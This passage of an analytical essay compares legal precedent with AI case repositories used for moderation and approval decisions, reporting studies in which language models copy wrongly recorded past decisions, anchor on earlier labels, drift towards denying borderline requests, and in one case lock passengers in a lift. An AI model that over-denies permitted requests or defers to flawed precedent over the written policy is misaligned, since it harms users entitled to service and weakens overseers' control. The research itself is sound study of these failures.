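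Capps has a good explanation for why the mistake should spread. Capps thinks a mistaken precedent requires judges to pretend that the law had always been as the court said, rather than changing the law. If *Bivens* had simply changed the law on searches, a judge would have no reason to doubt her other views about the Constitution. But someone who discovers that they were wrong about one amendment all along should wonder about the rest. Drift could then reach the Constitution's text, because the judge would now read the silence of the other amendments differently.

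The order of cases can matter even more than in the reason model. Add a third question, whether people can sue under the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. Suppose the judge divides up her 0.15 confidence in the Fourth Amendment right like this:

| If the Fourth Amendment implies a right to sue, so does | Confidence before *Bivens* |
|---|---|
| The Third and the Eighth | 0.060 |
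| The Third only | 0.040 |
| The Eighth only | 0.005 |
| Neither | 0.045 |

After *Bivens*, the order of the next two cases determines whether both plaintiffs win or both lose. The judge's confidence is 0.67 for the Third Amendment claim and 0.43 for the Eighth. Suppose each new ruling becomes binding, so that she must treat it as certain. If the Third Amendment case comes first, that plaintiff wins. The judge's confidence in the Eighth Amendment claim then rises to 0.60, and the second plaintiff also wins. If the Eighth Amendment case comes first, that plaintiff loses. The judge's confidence in the Third Amendment claim then falls to 0.47, and the second plaintiff also loses.

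This happens because a judge has to treat a binding ruling as certain, even if she had doubts when she made it. The judge was only 67% confident in the Third Amendment claim, and even that depended on pretending that *Bivens* was right. A long series of such rulings could extend a mistake to questions that the original precedent alone would not have decided.

Following Capps's theory does not always extend a mistaken precedent. Lawyers have long disagreed about what a court should do with a case that closely resembles a wrong but binding precedent, because the court must either repeat the error or draw an arbitrary line. Capps says the judge should reach the result that would seem right if the precedent were true. A judge who thought that only something peculiar to searches could justify a right to sue might start with a probability of 0.02 that both the Third and Fourth Amendments support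 one, and 0.13 that only the Fourth does. After *Bivens*, that judge's confidence in the Third Amendment claim would be about 0.13, and the claim would fail.

Two conscientious judges can therefore disagree about how far the same precedent reaches. Capps counts this in the theory's favour because it charitably explains why judges so often split along ideological lines over whether to distinguish a case. But it also weakens the main argument for following mistaken decisions, which is that doing so lets people plan. To work out what *Bivens* means for a new kind of claim, a person would have to know what the judge believed before taking *Bivens* into account.

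On the other hand, the theory would probably slow the erosion of Marsh's ruling. When Lowe heard the first assistance-dog case, he was free under the reason model to follow his own view. Capps would have him ask what he would think of assistance animals if he were convinced that a risk outweighs a leash. He might conclude that safety matters more than he had thought, and rule for the airline. That is an advantage if Marsh was right, but otherwise it extends her mistake to assistance dogs.

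### Norms for a robot childminder

Horty, Ilaria Canavotto and Eric Pacuit have proposed using the reason model to give machines norms. Canavotto summarizes the idea in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues on a 2023 seminar. People would build up the norms by deciding what should be done in particular situations, as common-law courts do. One possible application is a robot that looks after children.

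Suppose a child asks the robot for scissors to finish a school project while a toddler is in the room. One parent says no because of the toddler, and the robot records that the toddler's presence outweighs the project. When the question comes up again with no new factor on the child's side, the robot refuses and can cite the earlier decision as its reason. The parents don't have to agree on general principles or write a complete set of rules in advance. This is an advantage because few people could list beforehand everything that matters about children and scissors.

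But the parent who happened to be at home has set the ranking for both of them. The other parent, who would have said yes, can now only look for exceptions, such as when the scissors have rounded tips or the child is at a high table. If the parents had also told the robot never to leave anything sharp near the toddler, that instruction would not limit the exceptions unless someone had entered it as a constraint. A program could check every new decision for consistency with the old ones, but Marsh's ruling and all three of Lowe's exceptions would have passed that check.

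## How a case repository for AI is built and used

The parents in that example settle their norms one request at a time, but AI developers more often begin with written principles. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and compares draft answers using principles picked at random from a list, and developers then train the model on the results.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much such principles can leave open. The researchers put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift, under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm, but it doesn't rank harms such as infection and imprisonment. A passenger told the model that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple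 who seemed unaware of this then asked for the lobby, and the model locked them in the lift. When the researchers said that some time had passed, it let them out, because holding them any longer risked doing more harm than good.

The rule "minimize harm" might cover only physical injury, or also distress and damage to reputation, and a model can switch unpredictably between these readings. Courts face the same vagueness but have stare decisis, and He et al. argue that Constitutional AI has nothing comparable. To reduce the inconsistency, they rewrite ambiguous rules and give the model written instructions for interpreting them. Each step made a panel of interpreters more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real conversations.

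In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares a model that has only the word "fair" with one that also has a stored set of fair decisions. The first relies on whatever the word usually meant in its training data, while the second has examples that its developers chose and can inspect. People can also agree on a case without agreeing on the reason, an idea Caputo takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Two people might both want an online service to treat children differently from adults, one because children are easily misled and the other because parents should decide.

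### From one question to a repository

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to build a case repository for AI and tried it on requests for legal advice. They began with 33 seed cases, many of them from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what its legal strategy should be. The company's games are free and have millions of players across the United States, and it makes money from small purchases, advertising and the sale of players' data, which its terms of service mention.

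Next, 20 legal experts met in six online workshops. They discussed which of five styles of answer they would be happy for a member of the public to receive, and which facts affected their choice. The styles were a warning that the question breaks the rules, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer that cites laws, and a follow-up question. For the game company, the experts named the states where it operates, whether its advertisers also collect data, whether children play, what kind of data it collects, and how it words its terms of service.

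GPT-4 then wrote variations that changed one of these dimensions at a time. For advertisers' data collection, it wrote three versions of the owner's question. In one the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data but keep it to themselves, and in the third they share it with the company.

In the last step, members of the public rate all five styles of answer to each version on how appropriate the answer is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. They can also edit the cases. Suppose they prefer the specific answer when advertisers collect nothing, but a follow-up question when advertisers share data. A model that later gets a question from a fitness app whose advertisers share data could use the second judgment as a precedent and ask for more information first.

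The choice of seed cases and dimensions shapes the cases generated from them. If every seed case had five dimensions and GPT-4 wrote three variations for each dimension, 33 questions would grow into 495 new cases. If no expert mentioned the size of the company, all 15 variations on the game question would describe a large one, and users could not tell from the repository whether size matters. The editing step reduces this risk somewhat, because members of the public can add dimensions that the experts missed.

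### Precedents against written rules

In *Case Law Grounding* (2025), Chen and Zhang, two members of that team, tested whether past decisions are a better guide than rules. A program first retrieves the 15 past cases most similar to the new one, using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A person or a language model then marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable, which is a simple form of distinguishing. Finally, the program adopts the most common decision among the chosen precedents, using the closest one to break any tie.

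In the experiment, the task for three Reddit communities was to decide whether to keep or remove a comment, and the task for two groups of social media users was to rate a post's toxicity from 1 to 5. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people from Reddit and 60 from a survey platform, and gave GPT-4 Turbo the same tasks. In the comparison condition, people and the model saw the community's published rules or a list of signs of toxicity instead of precedents.

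| Group | Gain from precedents, people (percentage points) | Gain from precedents, GPT-4 Turbo (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Users who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Users who had seen toxic posts and been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, which leaves less for precedents to clarify.

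The human results for Reddit come from few cases. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, with only one batch for r/Coronavirus, two for r/Games and three for r/AmItheAsshole. The model's gains are in the same direction, which makes the overall pattern more credible than any single figure.

After choosing precedents, people also gave their own decision, which could differ from the majority of those precedents. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than those of people who used rules, so reading the precedents was not enough to produce the gain. In r/AmItheAsshole, the free decisions were 20 points more accurate. Most groups therefore did better when the old decisions were binding, with r/AmItheAsshole the exception.

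"Accurate" here means matching what moderators did, or the group's average toxicity rating, which gives precedents from the same source an advantage. If the moderators of r/Games had gradually stopped enforcing one of their rules, a labeller who followed precedent would score well by ignoring it too, and one who applied the rule would score badly. The experiment is good evidence that cases convey a community's practice better than its rules do, but it doesn't test whether that practice still follows the rules.

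### Caputo's difficulties

Caputo wrote most of the essay in spring 2024, before starting to work with the team behind these two papers. It treats case-based alignment as a descendant of common-law reasoning and argues that it shares a problem Larry Alexander raised about legal analogies. Nothing in Feng and colleagues' process determines which similarities between two cases a model will rely on. A model might treat the fitness app like the game company because both share data, or because both owners write in a businesslike tone.

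More examples help, but nobody can supply enough to settle every question. Ten yes-or-no features of a case allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million.

Caputo also objects that experts choose the dimensions, which excludes considerations that matter to groups with no experts taking part. Caputo would instead start from principles chosen by the public. For example, a language model would generate borderline applications of "fairness", and people would say whether each one is fair and why. If supporters of different principles reached the same result in a case, developers could treat it as a fixed point. Unlike the original process, this would tie every case to a written principle when it enters the repository. But the model would determine which borderline cases people see, much as litigants determine which cases reach a court.

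A third concern is oversight. Congress can correct a court's reading of a statute, and courts can then reason from the correction. Caputo thinks a repository needs a similar form of correction, ideally through public deliberation about how models draw analogies. This seems right, because correcting one bad decision doesn't change the way of drawing analogies that led to it.

### Repositories in use

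Companies have taken the idea furthest in content moderation. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, on posts that set men and women against each other. The system's library holds 40,000 posts, each with one of four risk levels and a reason for it. For each new post, the system finds the 16 most similar cases, discards any that aren't similar enough, and assigns the most common risk level among the rest. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

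The main attraction of a case repository is that moderators can change the policy by relabelling old cases. In one test, a policy revision added exemptions, such as one for factual posts about one individual, and changed the correct label of 10,000 out of 50,000 posts. CaseLaw's precision, the share of posts given a label that should have had it, fell only from 84.6% to 82.9% on average across the four levels, while a conventionally fine-tuned model's fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. Relabelling is probably the best protection against drift that a repository has and case law lacks, since no court can re-decide thousands of its precedents in this way. But experts had already worked out the revised labels for this test. In ordinary use, moderators have to search for the affected cases, and any they miss will still count towards new decisions with their old labels.

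New decisions can also join the library. The program logs its decisions separately, moderators check a sample from each batch, and a batch qualifies if they agree with at least 95% of the labels. This should catch a general decline in quality, but it can miss errors concentrated in one kind of post. Suppose a batch of 1,000 posts includes 40 factual complaints about a former partner, which the policy allows, and the program has labelled all 40 as high risk. If everything else is correct, agreement is about 96% and the batch passes. When someone next posts such a complaint, most of the 16 nearest precedents may be wrong.

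Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, uses a model called KuaiMod that learns from decided cases during training and does not look them up afterwards (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, *VLM as Policy*, 2025). Each day the company collects videos that many users report, dislike or criticise, along with popular and highly rated ones. Where the model disagrees with the users' reaction, human reviewers assign the final label, and a few hundred such cases go into the next update. The list of violations has also grown from 15 kinds in the first version to more than 100 in the deployed one, some of them first suggested by a language model.

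Users reported videos 19% to 24% less often in the two parts of the platform where Kuaishou tested the system. This drop is a benefit, but it measures users' satisfaction rather than agreement with the written guidelines. The daily selection also resembles litigation, because a wrong decision that agrees with users' reactions never reaches a reviewer.

If Kuaishou has kept updating KuaiMod daily, the system has been through hundreds of labelling rounds. CaseLaw's 20 moderators labelled its starting cases in five rounds, and later batches are added at irregular intervals. Neither company reports whether the same post or video would still get its original label, so neither system provides a measurement of drift.

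### Five choices that affect drift

The four projects differ in ways that determine how far one decision can influence the next.

| | Do new judgments return? | Who makes them? | What guides the labeller? | Are reasons stored? | How does it find similar cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Yes, while people build the repository | The public | The case and five answers | No, only ratings | Left open |
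| Chen and Zhang | No | People or a model | Cases or rules | No | Embedding of the whole text |
| CaseLaw | Yes, after an audit | A program, with human checks | Cases | Yes, but they do not affect votes | Embedding of a structured summary |
| KuaiMod | Yes, through training | A model, with human review of disputed cases | Patterns learned from cases | Yes, written by a model | No search |

If new judgments are not added to the repository, every new case is compared with the same original decisions. A mistake in one of those decisions leads to errors in similar cases, but those errors don't become precedents. Nor can a chain of likenesses form, because a decision about a car never becomes a precedent for one about a coffee pot. However, the repository goes out of date. If new judgments are added, it keeps up with new material, but each copied decision makes the next copy more likely, as in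 the Pólya urn. An audit weakens this feedback to the extent that the auditors check judgments against the policy instead of the precedents.

If ten moderators judge sarcastic posts, their errors may partly cancel, as Cardozo hoped judges' eccentricities would. But a single model that misreads sarcasm will tend to misread it in the same direction every time. When the repository later returns those judgments as precedents, they look like a settled line of authority. Human labellers can also drift together, particularly if they see the recorded label before forming their own view.

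Whether a labeller does better with the written rules, past cases or both depends on the model. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, asked two models, Jev and Laya, which community rule a Reddit comment had broken, if any. In six large communities, adding five similar past cases to the full list of rules raised Jev's accuracy from 52.7% to 65.1%, but lowered Laya's from 38.1% to 36.7%. A labeller who sees only the rules cannot copy earlier mistakes, but may read the same words differently each time. If the labeller sees only cases, there is no text to correct a practice that has drifted from the rules. With both, the outcome depends on which has more influence. Yao (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, found that recorded decisions alone can change a model's answer to a borderline request.

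Another of Mazzoni and Failla's results shows how a rule could disappear. When Jev saw only cases, it could choose only rules that at least one of the retrieved cases had broken. On a wider set of communities, it identified the right rule for 26.5% of the offending comments with cases alone, compared with 43.9% when it had the cases and all the rules. Its overall accuracy was still higher with cases alone, at 58.3% against 53.6%, because it cleared more of the innocent comments. If those judgments went back into the repository, a rarely enforced rule would gain even fewer precedents, and the overall accuracy figure would not show this.

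Stored reasons limit how a later labeller can use a case. Suppose moderators removed a comment that invited people to a chat group for a game. If they stored no reason, a labeller can treat the case as a precedent against advertising, against chat groups or against that game. A stored reason helps the labeller properly distinguish the case from a new one, and lets an auditor check the reason against the written policy. But a broadly worded reason can also be applied to more cases, as the park court's scooter holding was. Stored reasons also may not come from the reviewer. In KuaiMod, a language model receives the label and writes an explanation for it. People correct faulty explanations, but even a sound one may not be the reviewer's actual reason, and the next version of the model learns from it.

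The last choice is how to measure similarity. An embedding of the whole text can reflect anything in it, including details irrelevant to the policy. The three versions of the game company's question share most of their content, so their embeddings would probably be close even if people judged them differently. The alternative is to compare selected features. CaseLaw uses a model called NoteCap to pick out suspicious phrases, the main claim, the topic and the type of expression. In a test on 2,000 posts, this raised precision on safe posts from 66.0% to 85.6%. But a fixed list of features omits any consideration not on it, so labellers may never see the precedents that would help them make a sensible new exception.

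The summary must also be repeatable. When the researchers replaced NoteCap with GPT-6.1-sol and ran it five times, the five nearest precedents varied between runs for 11.6% of safe posts. A post's label could therefore depend on which run produced its summary. If that label were added to the library, the random variation would affect later posts.

Even a good measure of similarity favours whatever is common in the library. When Lu and colleagues at Xiaohongshu kept the library at 40,000 cases but made the most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest, the share of posts that the program identified correctly for its worst label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Large numbers of near-duplicates also reduced accuracy. They therefore recommend balancing the labels and admitting cases that differ from one another. Adding each day's decisions to the library without selection would do neither,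 because ordinary traffic contains many similar posts and far more of some labels than others.

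## What three past decisions do to a model's next one

A case repository can drift only if its stored decisions change later ones. Yao and colleagues measured the effect of past decisions on the next one in an experiment published in November 2026. They gave language models a written policy, a new request and three past cases, then changed only the decisions recorded for those cases. The set-up resembles Chen and Zhang's case law grounding, except that the prompt also includes the rules and instructions to apply them.

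### A refund for a missing co-op mode

In one test, a customer asks the online game shop Steam to refund a survival game they bought nine days ago and have played for three hours. An update has since removed the online co-op mode that the shop advertised. Steam's policy, as the researchers paraphrase it, guarantees a refund to customers who ask within 14 days of purchase and have played for less than two hours. Other customers can still ask, but they have no guarantee, so this request could reasonably be granted or refused.

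The three past cases closely resemble the request, but each has details that weaken the case for a refund. One customer wants a refund for in-game currency, another has a cheating ban on the game, and a third bought it 200 days ago and has played for 120 hours. Without past cases, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the original request in one of six tries. With the three cases recorded as denials, it never approved the request. With them recorded as approvals, it approved the request all six times, and one of its explanations began "as in similar past cases". The policy rules out the first two refunds, so the model had enough information to detect that those two approvals were wrong.

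### Changing the decisions and the facts separately

For the main experiment, one researcher paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, eBay, Best Buy and the US tax authority, and wrote 310 requests meant as close calls. The team kept the 65 that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four tries. Each request had six near-copies, three that the researcher thought should be approved under the policy and three that should be denied. Human annotators later checked 20 of the near-copies and agreed with the researcher on every one.

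DeepSeek received either the approvable or the deniable set, with approvals, denials or no decisions attached. Each figure below is DeepSeek's approval rate for the new request over 390 tries.

| Facts of the three past cases | Recorded as denials | No decisions shown | Recorded as approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvable | 5.6% | 33.1% | 44.1% |
| Deniable | 28.7% | 59.2% | 73.6% |

The label effect is the rise in approval when the recorded decisions switch from deny to approve. It was 38.5 points with approvable facts and 44.9 with deniable ones, an average of 41.7. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had a label effect of 32.7 points on the same requests. The researchers also wrote policies for six fictional shops and insurers, which could not have been in any model's training data. On 34 borderline requests under those policies, the label effect was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna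 and 30.9 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The 95% intervals extend roughly 10 to 15 points either side of these figures, so every interval is well above zero.

Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced its label effect on the fictional policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points. It also became stricter, which may account for part of the reduction. When shown no past cases, it approved 25% of requests instead of 54%.

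The facts had the opposite effect. When the past cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek approved the new request about 26 points less often after three approvable cases than after three deniable ones. For Luna the difference was 21 points.

Three mistakes in the same direction influenced DeepSeek far more than three correct decisions did, because the two effects add up when the record is wrong and partly cancel when it is correct. DeepSeek's approval rate was 28.7% after three deniable cases recorded as denials and 44.1% after three approvable cases recorded as approvals, a difference of about 15 points. When the records were wrong, the rate was 5.6% after three approvable cases recorded as denials and 73.6% after three deniable cases recorded as approvals, a difference of 68 points.

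Correct precedents also made DeepSeek stricter. Without past cases, it approved 55.1% of the requests, more than with correct precedents of either kind. The lookup itself probably wasn't the cause, because in a later run the approval rate was about the same when the lookup found nothing (53.6%) as when there was no lookup (55.6%).

### Why good precedents hurt a request

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the seemingly odd result that three deserving cases count against a similar one. The model may use the approvable cases to work out what the new request lacks. For example, a customer who played for three hours is visibly over the limit next to three customers who played for under two. Alternatively, good cases may raise the standard, as an average essay can get a lower mark after three excellent ones.

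To check whether the facts were only helping the model reach the right answer, three people judged 40 of the 65 requests from the policy alone, without seeing any past cases. They settled on approval for 19, denial for 20 and "insufficient information" for one. If the facts were only helping, they should have lowered approval mainly on the requests that people denied. Approvable facts lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 23.3 points on those requests, but also by 24.6 points on the ones people approved, so they moved the model away from the human answer about as much as towards it. With so few requests, however, the true difference between the two drops could be as large as 25 points in either direction.

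These judgments do not show which explanation is right, because both predict that approval will fall on requests that people would approve. When the cases reveal that a request lacks something, the model may become less likely to approve it, even where the policy doesn't make that decisive. For example, a Steam customer who has played for three hours loses the guaranteed refund but can still be given a discretionary one. A better test would use approvable cases that rely on a different rule than near-copies of the request do, so that they reveal nothing missing from it. If approval still fell, the cases would have to be raising the standard. Hardly any of the cases in the study were of this kind.

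### Other people's requests and clearer cases

The label effect depended heavily on how closely the past cases resembled the request. When the researchers replaced a request's own near-copies with those of another request under the same policy, DeepSeek's label effect fell from 42.7 points to 9.0, with an interval that just reaches zero. The facts still lowered approval by 22.3 points, compared with 29.0 for the request's own near-copies. On the fictional policies, other clear cases under the same policy gave label effects of 15 to 23 points, so nine points is not a general figure for loosely related cases.

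A repository that receives many similar requests will often retrieve near-copies, so the larger effect may be common in practice. But the effect is smaller when the decisions are easy. The researchers tested 72 further cases, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied, using near-copies of other requests as precedents. The label effect was 4.0 points, compared with 11.5 for borderline requests in the same test. The effect was about zero on cases that DeepSeek always denied when it saw no precedents.

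None of those clearer cases came with near-copies of its own. Luna's results suggest that near-copies would have influenced the model more. Without precedents, Luna decided 45 of the 65 public-policy requests the same way in all six tries, yet switching the decisions on their near-copies still changed its approval rate by 27.2 points.

In another test, the right answer followed from a simple calculation, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without precedents, 93.8% with correctly decided precedents and 81.2% when all three recorded decisions were wrong. The gap between the last two figures could be due to chance, since there were only 24 cases.

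### When a quarter of the record is wrong

Yao and colleagues then built a store of 468 past cases under the fictional policies and reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions at random. For each of the 34 borderline requests, a keyword search retrieved the three most similar cases. The researchers compared DeepSeek's decisions with those it gave with a clean store, counting changes toward the wrong entries and subtracting changes away from them. The net shift toward the wrong entries was 18.3 points, rising to 40.2 when they were the ones the search ranked highest. Asking DeepSeek four times and taking the majority did not help, because it made much the same mistake each time.

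A possible remedy is to have a model decide each retrieved case again, using only its facts and the policy, and to show the new decision in place of the stored one.

| What DeepSeek saw | Shift, errors at random | Shift, errors in the top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with their stored decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| The same, with an instruction to work out each decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
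| Cases without decisions | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Cases that DeepSeek had decided again | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| Cases that Claude Haiku 5.5 had decided again | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

Deciding the cases again removed most of the shift, and an instruction to be careful removed much less of it. Small differences between the rows mean little, since even a model that saw no past cases had a shift of 7.8 points.

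The remedy looks weaker on the measure the researchers chose in advance, which also counts errors by the model that decides the cases again. On that measure, four versions of the remedy cut the shift by 31% to 50%, short of the 70% goal, and none of the reductions was clearly different from zero. Even with a clean store, deciding the cases again changed 22% to 30% of DeepSeek's final decisions, compared with 15% when the researchers repeated the original procedure. DeepSeek also had an advantage as a checker because it had confirmed many of the correct decisions when the researchers built the store.

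On 44 clearer cases, DeepSeek was less accurate without precedents (89.4%) than with precedents from the store (94.7%), even though a quarter of the decisions in the store were wrong.

It probably matters that the checking model could not see the old decision. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 222 items from a compliance system for messaging campaigns, all of which an earlier model had put in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it judged them without the earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. The researchers also attached wrong labels to items the earlier model had got right. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these correctly without a label, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of them when the prompt included it.

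A warning to disregard the earlier label removed the average loss of accuracy on those items, but it did not work for numerical scores. In the main experiment, eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes after seeing a randomly chosen earlier score below the pass mark of 4. Seven gave lower scores when they saw one, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. In a follow-up with GPT-4.1 and one of the texts, the warning did not help, and step-by-step reasoning increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. The prompts with an earlier score also described the text as a revision, so the earlier score may not account for the whole effect. Still, a model that audits a repository should probably make its own decision before it sees the stored one.

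### Earlier judgments in the same conversation

A model can also be influenced by cases that nobody retrieved for it. To save money, developers often have a model judge many items in one conversation or prompt, where it can see its earlier answers.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models with about 84,000 calls. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. Each judgment came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split. A model's usual answer changed in 15.3% of the comparisons. Five earlier answers had about as much influence as fifty. Judgments shifted roughly twice as far on items where a model's answers were inconsistent in fresh conversations as on other items.

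The scores in Temkit's paper seem to contradict its description of the models as following the earlier answers. "No" answers became about 11 percentage points less common after a mostly-no history and 10 points less common after a balanced one, while "yes" answers became 5 points more common after a mostly-yes history. So every kind of history made the models more lenient on average, and the mostly-no history had the largest effect. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, always rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" when it saw only that comment, but always accepted it after ten mostly negative judgments. The earlier answers were correct, so the rejected items were in fact bad, and a rude comment may have looked mild beside them. That would fit the effect of facts in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

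Li and Ding (2026) found a similar pattern in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, where three models each judged 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that immediately followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The other two models were also less likely to accept a proposal right after accepting one.

These two studies do not separate the influence of earlier decisions from the influence of the items themselves. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tests each separately, using five smaller open-weight models that judged items in batches of 25. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of later decisions, and replacing the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%. On two of the three tasks, assigning items to different random batches changed 11% to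 22% of decisions, while overall agreement with human labels hardly changed. A developer who tracked only accuracy could therefore miss these changes.

Yao and colleagues looked for the same kind of influence in one small test. DeepSeek decided three clear cases and then a borderline request in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

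### One link in a chain

Suppose two companies have the same policy and the same three past cases, all of which deserved denial. One company denied them, and the other approved them by mistake. At the rates in the main experiment, DeepSeek would approve 29% of borderline near-copies at the first company and 74% at the second. Path dependence requires this kind of step, in which a mistake in the record changes the next decision while the policy and the facts stay the same.

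Recorded denials influenced DeepSeek more than recorded approvals. Denials lowered its approval rate by about 29 percentage points on average compared with the same cases without decisions, while approvals raised it by about 13. A repository with equal numbers of each could therefore still push the model towards denial. With correct precedents, DeepSeek approved about 36% of borderline requests on average, whereas people approved about half of those they judged. If each new batch of decisions made the model a little stricter, the repository would drift towards denial even if no recorded decision was clearly wrong.

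Nobody can calculate that drift from these figures, because the study covers single decisions, not a stream of them. DeepSeek's answers were never added to the store, and the researchers say that precedents retrieved from a real stream of requests have yet to be studied. In the main experiment, the three recorded decisions always agreed, and the past cases were mostly clearer than the request. A working repository would also store borderline requests, often with conflicting decisions. If two near-copies are marked approve and one is marked deny, the label effect might shrink to a third of its size, or the model might follow the majority. A long chain of decisions would behave very differently in the two cases.

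## What happens when decisions become the next round's precedents

If Yao and colleagues had added DeepSeek's answers to the store, each batch of decisions would have influenced the next. No published study seems to have followed a store of decided cases through many labelling rounds under an unchanged policy and measured whether the decisions change.

*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes what is probably the closest deployed example, an automated approval system revised over 22 days. The comparison is only partial, because the revisions changed the system's rules, not a set of stored cases. But when the rules left cases open, the language model that decided them rejected too many, although about 75% of cases should have passed. DeepSeek's lean towards denial may therefore be fairly common.

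### Running the approval rates forward

Yao and colleagues' approval rates allow a rough calculation, which is an illustration and not one of their findings. Averaged over the two kinds of facts, DeepSeek approved about 59% of borderline requests after three recorded approvals and 17% after three recorded denials. Suppose a mixed record has an effect in proportion to its mix. If *x* is the share of approvals among the stored precedents, the approval rate in the next round is then

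0.172 + 0.417*x*.

DeepSeek approved about 55% of these requests without precedents, so that is a natural place to start.

| Approvals in the first store | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 26% | 28% | 29% | 29% |
| 55% | 40% | 34% | 31% | 30% | 29% |
| 90% | 55% | 40% | 34% | 31% | 29% |

These figures hold if the stored decisions are unrelated to the facts of their cases. If every stored decision matched its facts, the line would be 0.287 + 0.154*x*, and the approval rate would settle near 34%. In either case, even though nobody has changed the policy, DeepSeek's approval rate ends up well below that of people, who approved about half of these requests.

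The calculation also assumes that every request is borderline and has three near-copies in the store, that each round's decisions replace the previous ones, and that nobody reviews them. The straight line is the most doubtful assumption, because the experiment that supplied these rates only tested cases where the three recorded decisions agreed.

The table shows drift without lasting path dependence. A store that starts with 10% approvals and one that starts with 90% end up with the same share of approvals, because each round removes more than half of the difference between them. In the Pólya urn, by contrast, the chance of drawing red equals the share of red balls, so nothing pulls the share back after an unusual start.

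The first cases matter for longer if the store keeps them. Suppose two companies each begin with 20 cases, one with 20% approvals and the other with 80%, and add new decisions one at a time. If decisions followed the 0.417 line, the companies' approval rates would still be about 24 percentage points apart on average when each store held 100 cases, and 6 points apart at 1,000. A customer of a young company could lose because of its first few decisions, even if those decisions would eventually stop mattering.

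Permanent differences require stronger feedback. Suppose a model is influenced by the majority of the three precedents it sees. One more percentage point of approvals in the store has the largest effect when the store is evenly divided, where it raises the chance of an approving majority by 1.5 points. Two companies' approval rates could therefore differ permanently only if the label effect exceeded about 67 points. Suppose the effect were 90 points, with the model approving 5% of cases after seeing a majority of denials and 95% after seeing a majority of approvals. A large store that started slightly below half approvals would then settle near 6%, and one that started slightly above half would settle near 94%. The largest average label effect in Yao and colleagues' experiments was 55 points, which is below the 67-point threshold.

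### A chain of labellers

Researchers who study language change have a general theory of such feedback. In iterated learning, each person learns from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out where such a chain ends.

Suppose a moderation policy bans "advertising". A labeller can read this broadly, to include unpaid recommendations, or narrowly, as paid promotion only. Before seeing any decisions, each labeller gives the broad reading a prior probability of 25%. A labeller who adopts the broad reading removes an unpaid recommendation 90% of the time, and one who adopts the narrow reading removes it by mistake 10% of the time.

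Each labeller sees one decision by the previous labeller and updates the prior using Bayes' rule. If that labeller removed the post, the broad reading gets a weight of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the narrow one 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, so the probability of the broad reading rises to 75%. If that labeller kept the post, the probability falls to about 4%. The new labeller then samples a reading, meaning they pick one at random with these probabilities, and uses it to decide the next post.

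If the first labeller is certain to read the rule broadly, the chance that the next one does too is 68%. For the next three labellers it is 49%, 39% and 33%, and it keeps falling towards the prior of 25%. If the first labeller is certain to read the rule narrowly, the chance of a broad reading rises towards 25% instead.

To see why, call the prior probability of the broad reading *p*. A labeller who follows a narrow predecessor becomes broad with probability

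Σ P(*d* | narrow) × P(broad | *d*),

where the sum covers every decision *d* the predecessor might make. By Bayes' rule, P(broad | *d*) equals *p* × P(*d* | broad) / P(*d*). The chance of moving from narrow to broad is therefore *pK*, where

*K* = Σ P(*d* | broad) × P(*d* | narrow) / P(*d*).

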